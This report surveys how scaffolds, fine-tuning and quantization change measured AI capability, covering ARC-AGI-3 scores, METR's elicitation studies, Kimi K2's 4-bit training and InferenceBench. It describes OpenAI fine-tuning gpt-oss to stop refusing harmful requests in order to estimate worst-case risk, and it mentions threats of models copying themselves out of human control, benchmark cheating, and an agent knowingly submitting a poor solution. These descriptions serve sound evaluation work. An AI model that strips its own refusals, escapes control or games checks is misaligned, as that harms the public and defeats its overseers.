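Summarizing old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap and raised the score on all four games. Preserving reasoning then added 35 points for a model that wasn't invited to keep notes, but the final score was only about 9 points above the version with summaries and notes. Preserved reasoning may therefore partly replace notes that the model could write for itself.

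These figures are uncertain, as Lencevicius acknowledges. He chose games with a large known gap and counted one run for each game and configuration. Two runs of one game in the same configuration scored 58 and 18. In another case, counting an earlier run instead of its replacement would raise the third average from 36 to 50. Errors of this size would not erase the first step, but they make the exact shares unreliable.

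### Opus 5 at 30% and 99.95%

Strands Agents, a team that develops open-source software for building agents, reports a much larger gain. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score, achieved with Claude Opus 5, with the model's official 30.16%.

The two scores almost certainly come from different games. The official run used the semi-private games. Strands Agents mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, and *Schema* (2026) notes that ARC Prize does not release the other sets for general academic use. There is no reliable way to correct for this difference, because ARC Prize's descriptions of the public games' difficulty conflict. The March paper calls them easier, while the foundation's current testing policy calls them harder.

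ARC Prize never lists scores on the public games on its official leaderboard, because developers can study those games before they build a scaffold. To demonstrate the problem, it published a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

Strands Agents says its scaffold is the same minimal one that developers use in their products. The basic loop and the file and shell tools may well be general, but the published code adapts them to ARC-AGI-3. It turns each grid into text, adds every board and action to a log file, and makes the model write its next moves to another file. The log and tools follow PRO-LONG, a design that Duke University researchers tested on ARC-AGI-3 and the dungeon game NetHack. The code in the post contains no rules for particular games, so the scaffold seems fitted to the test's format but not to its solutions.

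The scaffold also let Opus 5 write and run programs, which the official test did not. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. Its score therefore reflects different games, a record of every move and the ability to run code. Strands Agents does not separate these effects.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, in which several models played the public games with the same coding tools, with and without the complete log. The log added 18 points on average and at most 21 for any model. With it, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.4%, so both would have scored above 20% with the coding tools alone. Both had scored about half a percent on the official test. This suggests that the tools mattered at least as much as the log, though the official test used different games, which may explain part of the rise.

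NVIDIA reports that Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games, completing all 183 levels, with a scaffold that NVIDIA first built for optimizing code. This makes the Strands Agents result more believable. But NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference between 30% and 100% to its scaffold, because the reasoning setting and test conditions also differed. The same warning applies to the Strands Agents result.

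How well such scaffolds work on unfamiliar games is less clear. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the rest. With an early version of the Duke scaffold, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. Opus 5 has since completed every public game with more than one scaffold, so that failure was probably due partly to the older model. A run on the semi-private games would be a much stronger test.

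### Did the scaffold add an ability?

The score difference between these two scaffolds is better described as the Standard scaffold taking away something Astra needs than as the Provider Adapter making Astra more capable. The Provider Adapter supplies no hints, code or outside information, and the reasoning and summaries it preserves are Astra's own. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. A human tester who forgot every thought after each move would presumably do much worse too.

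However, the games are still possible with the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% with it, while Sol had scored 7.8%. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote unusually precise notes in its own compact notation, recording the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its unfinished plans. The Standard scaffold therefore measures a real skill, choosing what to write down before the rest is lost.

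Earlier models also failed for reasons other than poor memory. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. It kept using this theory on the second level and never recovered, and a scaffold with better memory would have preserved the mistake.

The first reading is more convincing for the coding scaffolds. When ARC Prize tried Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then programs that modeled combat and moving patrols. Astra's weights already contained the ability to write these programs, but running them gave the model exact calculation and fast search. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

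### Which score is fair

ARC Prize prefers the Standard score for comparing models because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a human, and it believes such a system should be able to solve the games with that interface. The paper adds that a score obtained with a scaffold designed for the benchmark partly measures the designers' intelligence.

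OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with its settings, and that evaluators should use the settings that customers use. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this in a reply quoted by The Decoder. He considers general API settings fair if every user can access them and nobody developed them for the benchmark, but he rejects scaffolds made for the test. That rule allows the Provider Adapter but not the scaffold from Strands Agents. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", which he would tolerate as long as the settings and costs are clear.

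Both sides have a good case. Treating models identically can be unfair if one company trains its model to rely on preserved reasoning and another trains its model to keep written notes, because discarding the reasoning hurts the first model more. The Provider Adapter avoids this problem, but its scores depend partly on each company's memory software. It is the better guide to what a customer can get from a model, while the Standard score is better for comparing how models manage with the same limited memory. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

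A comparison between models still has to keep the scaffold fixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including in its own coverage. Both scores come from the semi-private games, but Astra's is from the Provider Adapter and Sol's is from the Standard scaffold. The valid comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% in the Standard scaffold. That difference accounts for 55 of the 92 points between the widely compared scores, and the other 37 appear only when Astra changes scaffolds. Comparing the models in the Provider Adapter would require Sol's score in it on the semi-private games, because its 38.3% comes from the public set.

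## METR and gpt-oss: testing how far a finished model can be raised

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings and left the model's weights the same. Evaluators also test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and developers use those scores to decide whether to release a model. A score from before the release may understate what a model can do a year later, after someone has built a better scaffold for it or trained it further. Evaluators therefore have to judge future versions too, and the most direct way to learn about those is to try some improvements in advance and measure how much they add.

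### What METR could add to GPT-4

METR (2024) did this with GPT-4. It tested both the base model and the versions OpenAI had released, so it could distinguish the gain due to OpenAI's post-training from the gain due to METR's own later work. The test set had 195 moderately easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server, copying a simple web game and answering hard science questions using a browser.

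METR's simplest scaffold only let the model run commands and Python code. Later versions added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked the best one.

| Model | Scaffold | Success rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | Simplest | 5% ± 2 |
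| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Simplest | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Most elaborate | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, which is not statistically significant. If the errors in the table are independent, the margin of error is ±6 points for OpenAI's gain and ±8.5 for METR's. METR's work may therefore have added nothing or as much as 16 points, but even 16 is below the low end of OpenAI's range, which is about 19.

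The measured gap between the two gains is probably somewhat too large. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and it chose some tasks because an agent of the time could sometimes solve them, which tends to exaggerate differences between such agents. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised fine-tuning but not RL. The tasks also weren't specifically dangerous ones. OpenAI may have trained less for dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for improvement on them.

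METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model as an agent, it is hard to make the model much more capable, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement. Later developments only partly support this conclusion. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, which already had competent post-training, yet reasoning training still improved results on several tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. METR's techniques of early 2024 would not have revealed that gain. The study is decent evidence about how much outsiders could improve a model with scaffolds and light fine-tuning, but it provides little evidence about what a developer could add with a new training method.

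### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own scaffolds

By 2026, companies had put far more work into programming scaffolds than METR had. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial products, each optimized for its company's models. If models performed much better with these than with METR's general-purpose scaffolds, METR's published time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time) would be too low.

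METR (2026) checked this with two models. It had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had tested GPT-5 in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and more copies rate them. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its tasks and compared the time horizons.

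To see how much the comparison depended on chance, METR repeatedly resampled the results at random. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about what a coin toss would give. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant either. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement over METR's scaffolds.

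These percentages show which scaffold is likely to be better, but not by how much. Time horizons are also imprecise. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gives a best estimate of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Running two scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of this error, but METR could still miss an improvement if one scaffold lengthened the horizon by a quarter.

METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for Codex. The researcher who ran the comparison doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be considerable. Too few tokens seems a less likely explanation for the result. Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code did not level off within its budget of 8 million tokens, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the preliminary estimate.

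The effect was small because all four scaffolds in METR's comparison already let the model run commands, see the results and keep working for millions of tokens, which left less for better prompts and helper agents to fix. Changing the scaffold raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 much more, from 62.7% to 99.9%, because the scaffold that produced the lower score discarded information the model needed.

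METR's 2024 study also suggests that it is much easier to hold a model back with a bad scaffold than to raise it far above what it can do with a sound, simple one. An open-source version of ReAct performed very poorly until METR made it shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. Even then, it did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, and so did AutoGPT, a popular agent program. This should reassure evaluators whose scaffolds already give the model the tools its task requires, but it is less reassuring for a task like ARC-AGI-3, where letting the model write and run its own programs may have helped a lot.

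Claude Code and Codex were also built for users who usually watch and correct them, while METR's tasks run unattended. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 completed a four-step plan, noticed that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that minor changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could moderately improve the products' results.

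Little systematic evidence exists beyond such comparisons. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent tests, to estimate how much scaffolds contribute. They call their work a first pass, and their data were too coarse to separate the effects of a scaffold's individual parts.

### OpenAI fine-tunes gpt-oss before releasing it

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it, because a developer can't take back weights once they are public. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

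OpenAI fine-tuned the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, and separately tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good RL software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own best RL methods, which filled the main gap in METR's 2024 study, where METR did not have full access to GPT-4's weights.

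Wallace and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models R1 (DeepSeek), Kimi K2 (Moonshot) and Qwen 3 Thinking (Alibaba). The fine-tuned model performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger protection. In biology, it matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological risk from open models but would not substantially advance the frontier, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

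Fine-tuning raised the biology scores considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. A refusal scores zero whatever the model knows, so testing only the released version would have been misleading. In cybersecurity, the original model did not refuse the test tasks, and fine-tuning improved it only slightly, within the margin of error. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning good approaches too early. The small gain fits METR's conclusion from 2024, since the model had already been trained extensively as an agent.

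The closer o3 was to the "High" level, the less reassuring the biology result is. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to that level because it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3. The estimated worst case may therefore have been only slightly below "High".

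The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its competitors. The competitors' worst-case capabilities must be at least as high as their measured scores, so the experiment probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

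### What the reviewers objected to

METR made 17 recommendations on a draft of the study. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented, including extra checks on one of the biology tests and more information on how often the model refused before and after fine-tuning.

The unresolved issue is that OpenAI has not published what a model must score to count as "High". It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Without them, outsiders can check how capable the fine-tuned model was, but not whether OpenAI applied a consistent standard.

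METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published review. The review covered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not address whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also left out attackers who build on someone else's work. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss at great expense for legitimate purposes and publish the result, which an attacker could then develop further.

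OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review its methods and results, rather than repeat the experiment, because such fine-tuning takes a lot of resources. The estimate therefore comes from the company that wanted to release the model. It also reflects the methods of mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data, better scaffolds or further pretraining might have raised the model's capabilities further. Because the weights will still be available when people have better methods, a worst-case estimate for an open model can become outdated.

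### Safety margins and repeated tests

Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers create a safety margin by treating a measured capability as a lower bound and applying protective measures before a model reaches the level that worries them. They gave the example of Anthropic, which at the time counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

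Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at such tasks half the time. Acting when it reaches 10% leaves room for a fivefold rise. In METR's GPT-4 study, better scaffolding multiplied the average success rate by about 1.3, while OpenAI's post-training multiplied it by six. A fivefold margin would have covered the gain from scaffolding but not the gain from post-training. This is one reason to test a model only after competent fine-tuning, as METR recommends.

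Companies have said little about the size of their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework, apparently Google DeepMind's, a score of 25% for how it accounts for later enhancements. In the framework, the company mentions a "safety buffer" and says it may test more often if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. But the assessment found too little detail on which enhancements the company considers or how it ensures the buffer is large enough. It also says reasoning models make the problem harder, because users can often improve them just by paying for more inference.

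Repeated tests need a smaller margin because each result only has to hold until the next test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It gathers the company's assessments into Risk Reports and includes provisions on their timing and on external review.

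Testing at fixed intervals assumes that capabilities won't rise too far between tests. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training brings a threefold gain each year, which would mean a factor of 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. These gains are small, but they are averages, and a single release can bring a much larger one. Reasoning training brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests when developers first used it, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

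METR instead states which later gains its conclusions cover. After testing GPT-5, it judged that "further incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or models copying themselves out of human control. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed, METR checked whether it was still an incremental step and found no critical changes in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools. This approach covers gains that continue the existing trend and requires a new assessment when a development departs from it.

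### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Union's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law also needs a rule for who is responsible for the result when another company fine-tunes the model.

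The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. A third of 10²⁵ FLOP is about three times the compute of Olmo 3's main pretraining run.

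The rule applies only to changes made by outsiders. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that fine-tuning by the original provider remains part of the same model's lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases, and their documentation duties cover only the modification. The FAQ also states that the guidelines are not legally binding.

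Results from DeepSeek and Cursor show that a modification's effect is only loosely related to the compute it uses, although the threshold is based on the assumption that the two roughly correspond. If another company had turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, it would have doubled V3's score on competition mathematics using about 5% of the original GPU time, far below the threshold. Composer 2 took about three times the compute of its Kimi base, according to Cursor, or nine times the threshold. The European Commission expected few modifications to qualify in 2025 and more later, so Composer 2 is the kind of case it had in mind.

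A compute threshold is practical because a company can calculate its compute before it starts training, and small developers avoid paperwork for minor changes. But the European Commission justifies the one-third figure by saying it expects such a modification to change the model significantly, and gives no measurements to support this. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, in a report for the EU's Joint Research Centre, stress that it is difficult to set a threshold for when an altered model counts as new. They suggest experiments to test how well measures such as fine-tuning compute predict changes in behaviour.

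The guidelines also argue that the original provider of a high-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change its risks. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and would need an experiment like OpenAI's on gpt-oss to do so. Scaffolds don't count toward the threshold because writing one takes no training compute. A company that builds a scaffold around someone else's model may become the provider of an AI system, with separate duties under the Act, but it doesn't become the provider of the model, however much the scaffold improves the results.

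## Kimi K2 Thinking: a model trained to run in four bits

Rounding the weights of someone else's finished model, like building a scaffold, takes too little compute to count toward the EU's threshold. But quantization doesn't improve the model's answers as a scaffold does, and it may make them slightly worse. In November 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model with a trillion parameters, most of them stored in 4 bits. Moonshot claims that this doubled the model's text generation speed without lowering its scores. Quantization can still lead to better results by making a model cheaper to run, so that users can afford longer reasoning and more attempts.

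### Rounding to four bits

Four bits can represent 16 different values. *USM-Lite* (2023), which describes how to compress a speech-recognition model, uses a simple scheme with 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. For a group of weights w, it works like this:

1. Set a scale s = max|w| / 7, so that the largest weight becomes 7 or −7.
2. Divide each weight by the scale and round the result: q = round(w / s).
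3. Store each q in 4 bits, and store s once for the whole group.
4. When the model runs, restore each weight as s × q.

Take the four weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.02. The largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.10, and no restored weight is off by more than 0.02. But if the group also contains a weight of 7.0, the scale rises to 1.0:

| Weight | q at s = 0.10 | Restored | q at s = 1.0 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
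| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.00 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.0 | – | – | 7 | 7.00 |

The outlier keeps its exact value, but three of the other four weights become zero and the fourth is off by 0.30. Developers limit this damage by giving each small block of weights its own scale, so an outlier only affects its own block. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used blocks of 128 weights. If each scale takes 16 bits, that adds an eighth of a bit per weight. Smaller blocks confine an outlier's effect to fewer weights but need more scales.

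Recent chips can compute directly with 4-bit formats with such blocks built in. In MXFP4, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 weights and averages about 4.5 bits per weight. Both formats replace the whole numbers with values that lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. NVFP4's scale fits each block more closely because it isn't limited to powers of two, as MXFP4's is.

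### Rounding after training or during it

Rounding every weight to the nearest available value ignores how much each weight matters. Two older methods, GPTQ (2022) and AWQ (2023), do better without further training. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues explain in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) that GPTQ corrects for rounding errors layer by layer. AWQ passes sample text through the model to find the most important groups of weights, then rescales them so that rounding distorts them less.

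Quantization-aware training (QAT) instead lets the model adapt to the rounding. According to *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020), developers usually simulate the rounding while they train or fine-tune the network. The training program keeps a precise copy of every weight, but the model computes its answers with the rounded values.

Training relies on small changes to a weight affecting the output, but a rounded weight usually doesn't change when the precise copy changes slightly. *USM-Lite* uses the standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding step when it calculates the update. Suppose the precise copy is 0.12 and the scale is 0.10, so the model computes with 0.10. If each update adds 0.01, the rounded weight stays at 0.10 until the copy passes 0.15, then jumps to 0.20. Meanwhile, the other weights adjust to the rounded values.

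*QUASAR* (2026), which proposes a new form of QAT, shows how the methods compare at different precisions. A model fine-tuned on mathematics averaged 46.1% on five tests at full precision. Rounding it after training gave these averages:

| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest value | 40.8 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| AWQ | 42.5 | 28.5 | 0.5 |
| GPTQ | 44.1 | 36.5 | 0.6 |

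At 2 bits, ordinary QAT scored 18.7% and the new version 29.6%. That is much better than a near-zero score, but still far below the original model's. At 4 bits, GPTQ came within two points of the original, which left little for QAT to recover.

### What Moonshot did

Kimi K2 Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain 384 small networks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token, plus one that it always uses, so it uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. According to the model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI applied QAT during post-training and rounded the weights of the mixture-of-experts layers, which hold most of the parameters, to 4-bit integers. In the announcement, *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot says it used QAT because quantization often substantially reduces the performance of models that write long chains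 of reasoning.

At 16 bits each, a trillion weights fill 2,000 gigabytes, and holding them takes at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits, they fill 500 gigabytes and need at least seven of those GPUs. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* gives the file size as 594 gigabytes. The extra presumably comes from the scaling factors and the layers that Moonshot didn't round. The file for an earlier model, Kimi K2 Instruct, was about a terabyte, or 8 bits per weight, so Kimi K2 Thinking's file is about 40% smaller than its predecessor's. The saving would be 75% if the earlier model had used 16 bits and every weight had been reduced to 4.

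Moonshot reports that generation became roughly twice as fast in "low-latency mode", where a server handles few requests at once. To write a token, the hardware has to read the weights it needs from memory, and with few requests this takes longer than the arithmetic. Reading 32 billion weights means moving 32 gigabytes at 8 bits and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. That would explain the doubled speed if Moonshot compared the model with an 8-bit version, but it doesn't name the baseline. On a busy server, each reading of the weights serves many requests, so arithmetic takes up more of the time. Moonshot rounded only the weights, which doesn't speed up the arithmetic, so the gain on a busy server is probably smaller.

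All of Moonshot's published scores come from the 4-bit version. Without tools, the model scored 94.5% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, against GPT-5's 94.6%, and 84.5% on the GPQA science questions, against GPT-5's 85.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 71.3%, against GPT-5's 74.9%. With tools, it scored 44.9% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, against 41.7% for GPT-5, which Moonshot measured itself.

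The results are good evidence that a 4-bit model could come close to the best models of late 2025. They don't support Moonshot's claim that the speed-up was "lossless", because the company published no scores for the same model at higher precision. Still, customers can run the version that Moonshot tested, which isn't always possible when a developer tests a 16-bit model and other people round its weights later.

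### How much accuracy rounding costs

Independent tests make Moonshot's claim plausible. Liu and colleagues tested R1's distilled models and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained with RL. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits usually lowered scores by about a point. The average score of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 48.7% to 47.4% across five tests. At 3 bits, it fell to 38.1% with the better of two methods. Scores fell up to four times as much on the hardest tests as on the easy ones, so an average can hide larger losses on difficult problems.

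Quantization also hurt QwQ-32B more than it hurt the distilled models. One model isn't much evidence about RL in general, but the result is a reason for developers of RL-trained models to check the effects of quantization carefully.

Lotfi and colleagues looked at what happens to the reasoning itself. The table shows results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

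| Version | Score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 85.6% | 5,200 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 |

Rounding only the weights to 4 bits largely preserved both accuracy and length. For the version in the third row, Lotfi and colleagues also rounded the activations, which are the model's intermediate results, and the cache that stores its earlier context, and the score fell by 19 points. The label "four-bit" can be misleading because it can refer to either version.

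Longer answers can also offset much of the reduction in data read. The 3-bit AWQ version reads 5.3 times less data per token than the 16-bit model, but it writes 4.5 times as many tokens. It therefore reads only 16% less data per answer, and it scores nearly 39 points lower.

Much of the lost accuracy came from the model continuing to reason after it had found the right solution. At 16 bits, the model got 72 of the 500 problems wrong, and in 19 of those it had reached the right solution during its reasoning. With 3-bit AWQ, it got 265 wrong and had reached the right solution in 139 of them. The rounded model's predictions differed most from the original's where the original was uncertain about the next word. At those points, the rounded model was more likely to write "wait", "but" or "alternatively" and start again.

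Lotfi and colleagues then lowered the probability of 50 such words, which shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23% on average and usually kept or improved accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues had appended "Wait" to make a model reason for longer, so the same word can help or hurt depending on the model. Lotfi and colleagues' experiment also suggests that part of the loss is a problem of elicitation, because rounding left some of the ability in place but made it less reliable.

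Larger models also tolerate rounding better. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only four points on average with 3-bit AWQ. K2 Thinking is about 70 times larger, so rounding may harm it even less, but neither study tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters.

Results at 2 bits are weaker and harder to interpret. In a small trial, *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) compared two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model on 40 mathematics problems. The 4-bit version solved 26 and the 2-bit version 20, a difference that could be due to chance. Words such as "wait" appeared more than twice as often in the 2-bit version's output. But the "2-bit" version took up 7.23 bits per weight because it stores lookup tables for each expert, so a low nominal bit width doesn't guarantee a small model.

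*Right On Q* (2026) gets better results at 2 and 3 bits by training the rounded model on its own answers, as RL does, instead of on fixed reference answers. This method scored highest in 48 of 54 comparisons with other methods. Its lead was usually largest on AIME and competitive programming, which need long reasoning. A likely explanation is that a rounded model makes small errors early in a long answer and then has to continue from them, which it never has to do when it trains on reference answers.

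### Why heavily trained models may lose more

The amount of pretraining also seems to matter. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues fitted a formula to 465 small pretraining runs. They found that rounding after training does more damage when a model has been trained on more text, and less when it has more parameters or is stored in more bits. A heavily trained model's weights are fitted more exactly to the data, so the same rounding error does more harm.

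Beyond some point, more pretraining can make the rounded model worse while the original continues to improve. This could be a problem for developers who train a small model for a long time because they plan to run it cheaply. It may also partly explain why small models lose more from rounding, since developers often train every size in a family on similar amounts of text, which gives the smaller ones more tokens per parameter.

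The models in the experiments had at most 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used for Olmo 3, so the formula may not hold at the scale of K2 Thinking. It also describes rounding after training, so QAT could avoid much of the damage.

### Turning cheaper tokens into better results

The simplest way to benefit from quantization is to run a larger model on the same hardware. A 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, and a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 16 at 4 bits, not counting the scales. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models of these sizes scored 55.5% and 72.6% on AIME 2024. The larger model would still be well ahead even if 4-bit rounding lowered its score by several points. Liu and colleagues also found that larger quantized models had a better combination of accuracy and speed than smaller 16-bit ones.

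Cheaper tokens can also pay for more attempts. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 10% of its attempts, and rounding lowers this to 9% while halving the price. The same budget then buys 16 attempts instead of 8. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

- 1 − 0.90⁸ = 57% for the original model
- 1 − 0.91¹⁶ = 78% for the rounded one

The rounded model would keep its advantage until its success rate per attempt fell to about 5%. Repeated sampling helps only if something can pick out the correct program. A user who can't tell which of 16 essays is best would get a slightly worse model at half the price. Attempts by the same model also tend to share mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller.

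K2 Thinking has a "heavy" mode that runs eight lines of reasoning at once and then combines them into one answer, without an outside checker. This raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 44.9% to 51.0% but took about eight times the usual computation. Quantization offsets part of that increase, but even with a twofold speed-up, heavy mode would need about four times the computing time of an ordinary run without quantization.

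Operators can also use the savings to run more agents in parallel. NVIDIA reports that, in a benchmark of coding agents, its GB300 system supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its previous generation when both run DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The newer system computes partly in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, but it also has newer chips, faster connections between them and better software. NVIDIA does not say how much of the gain comes from quantization.

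In RL, the model spends much of its time writing answers for the program to score. R1-Zero's run took 198 hours. Assuming for illustration that writing answers took 70% of that time, doubling the writing speed would shorten the run by nearly three days, to about 129 hours. The risk is that the model writes answers at one precision and learns from them at another. Khatri and colleagues found that even small differences between the two can lower the best performance RL can reach. QAT may help because the model also uses the rounded weights during training.

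### AI agents that speed up model serving

Quantization is one of many ways to make inference cheaper. Some need no training, such as improvements to serving software, which take effect as soon as an operator installs them. If AI agents can find such improvements, they can quickly make it affordable to run more copies of themselves.

*InferenceBench* (2026) tests this by giving an agent a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one H100 GPU and two hours to build the fastest server it can. The agent may install any software, quantize the model or write its own code. Four tasks measure the delay before the first token, the time per token in long answers, the number of simultaneous requests handled per second, and a combination of all three.

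Extreme quantization would be an easy way to cheat, so a server has to keep at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. A second AI agent inspects each run for other forms of cheating. If a server fails either check or doesn't work, it counts as no faster than the baseline, a plain PyTorch program.

| Method | Speed relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Best search program | 11.53 |
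| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best agent | 8.08 |
| vLLM with default settings | 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.25 |

The best agent was twice as fast as the serving program vLLM with its default settings. But a conventional search program that spent two hours trying different vLLM settings beat every agent on all four tasks. For this job, an operator would currently get more from the search program, at least if someone has already decided which settings to search.

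The agents mentioned quantization in 96% of the runs, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem, but a typical run tried only one set of non-default options. Some agents found a good configuration and then replaced it with a worse or broken one. If every run were scored on its best working configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 would rise from 3.89 to 7.77. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly lower with eight hours (3.24) than with two (3.37), partly because more of the longer runs ended with an invalid server.

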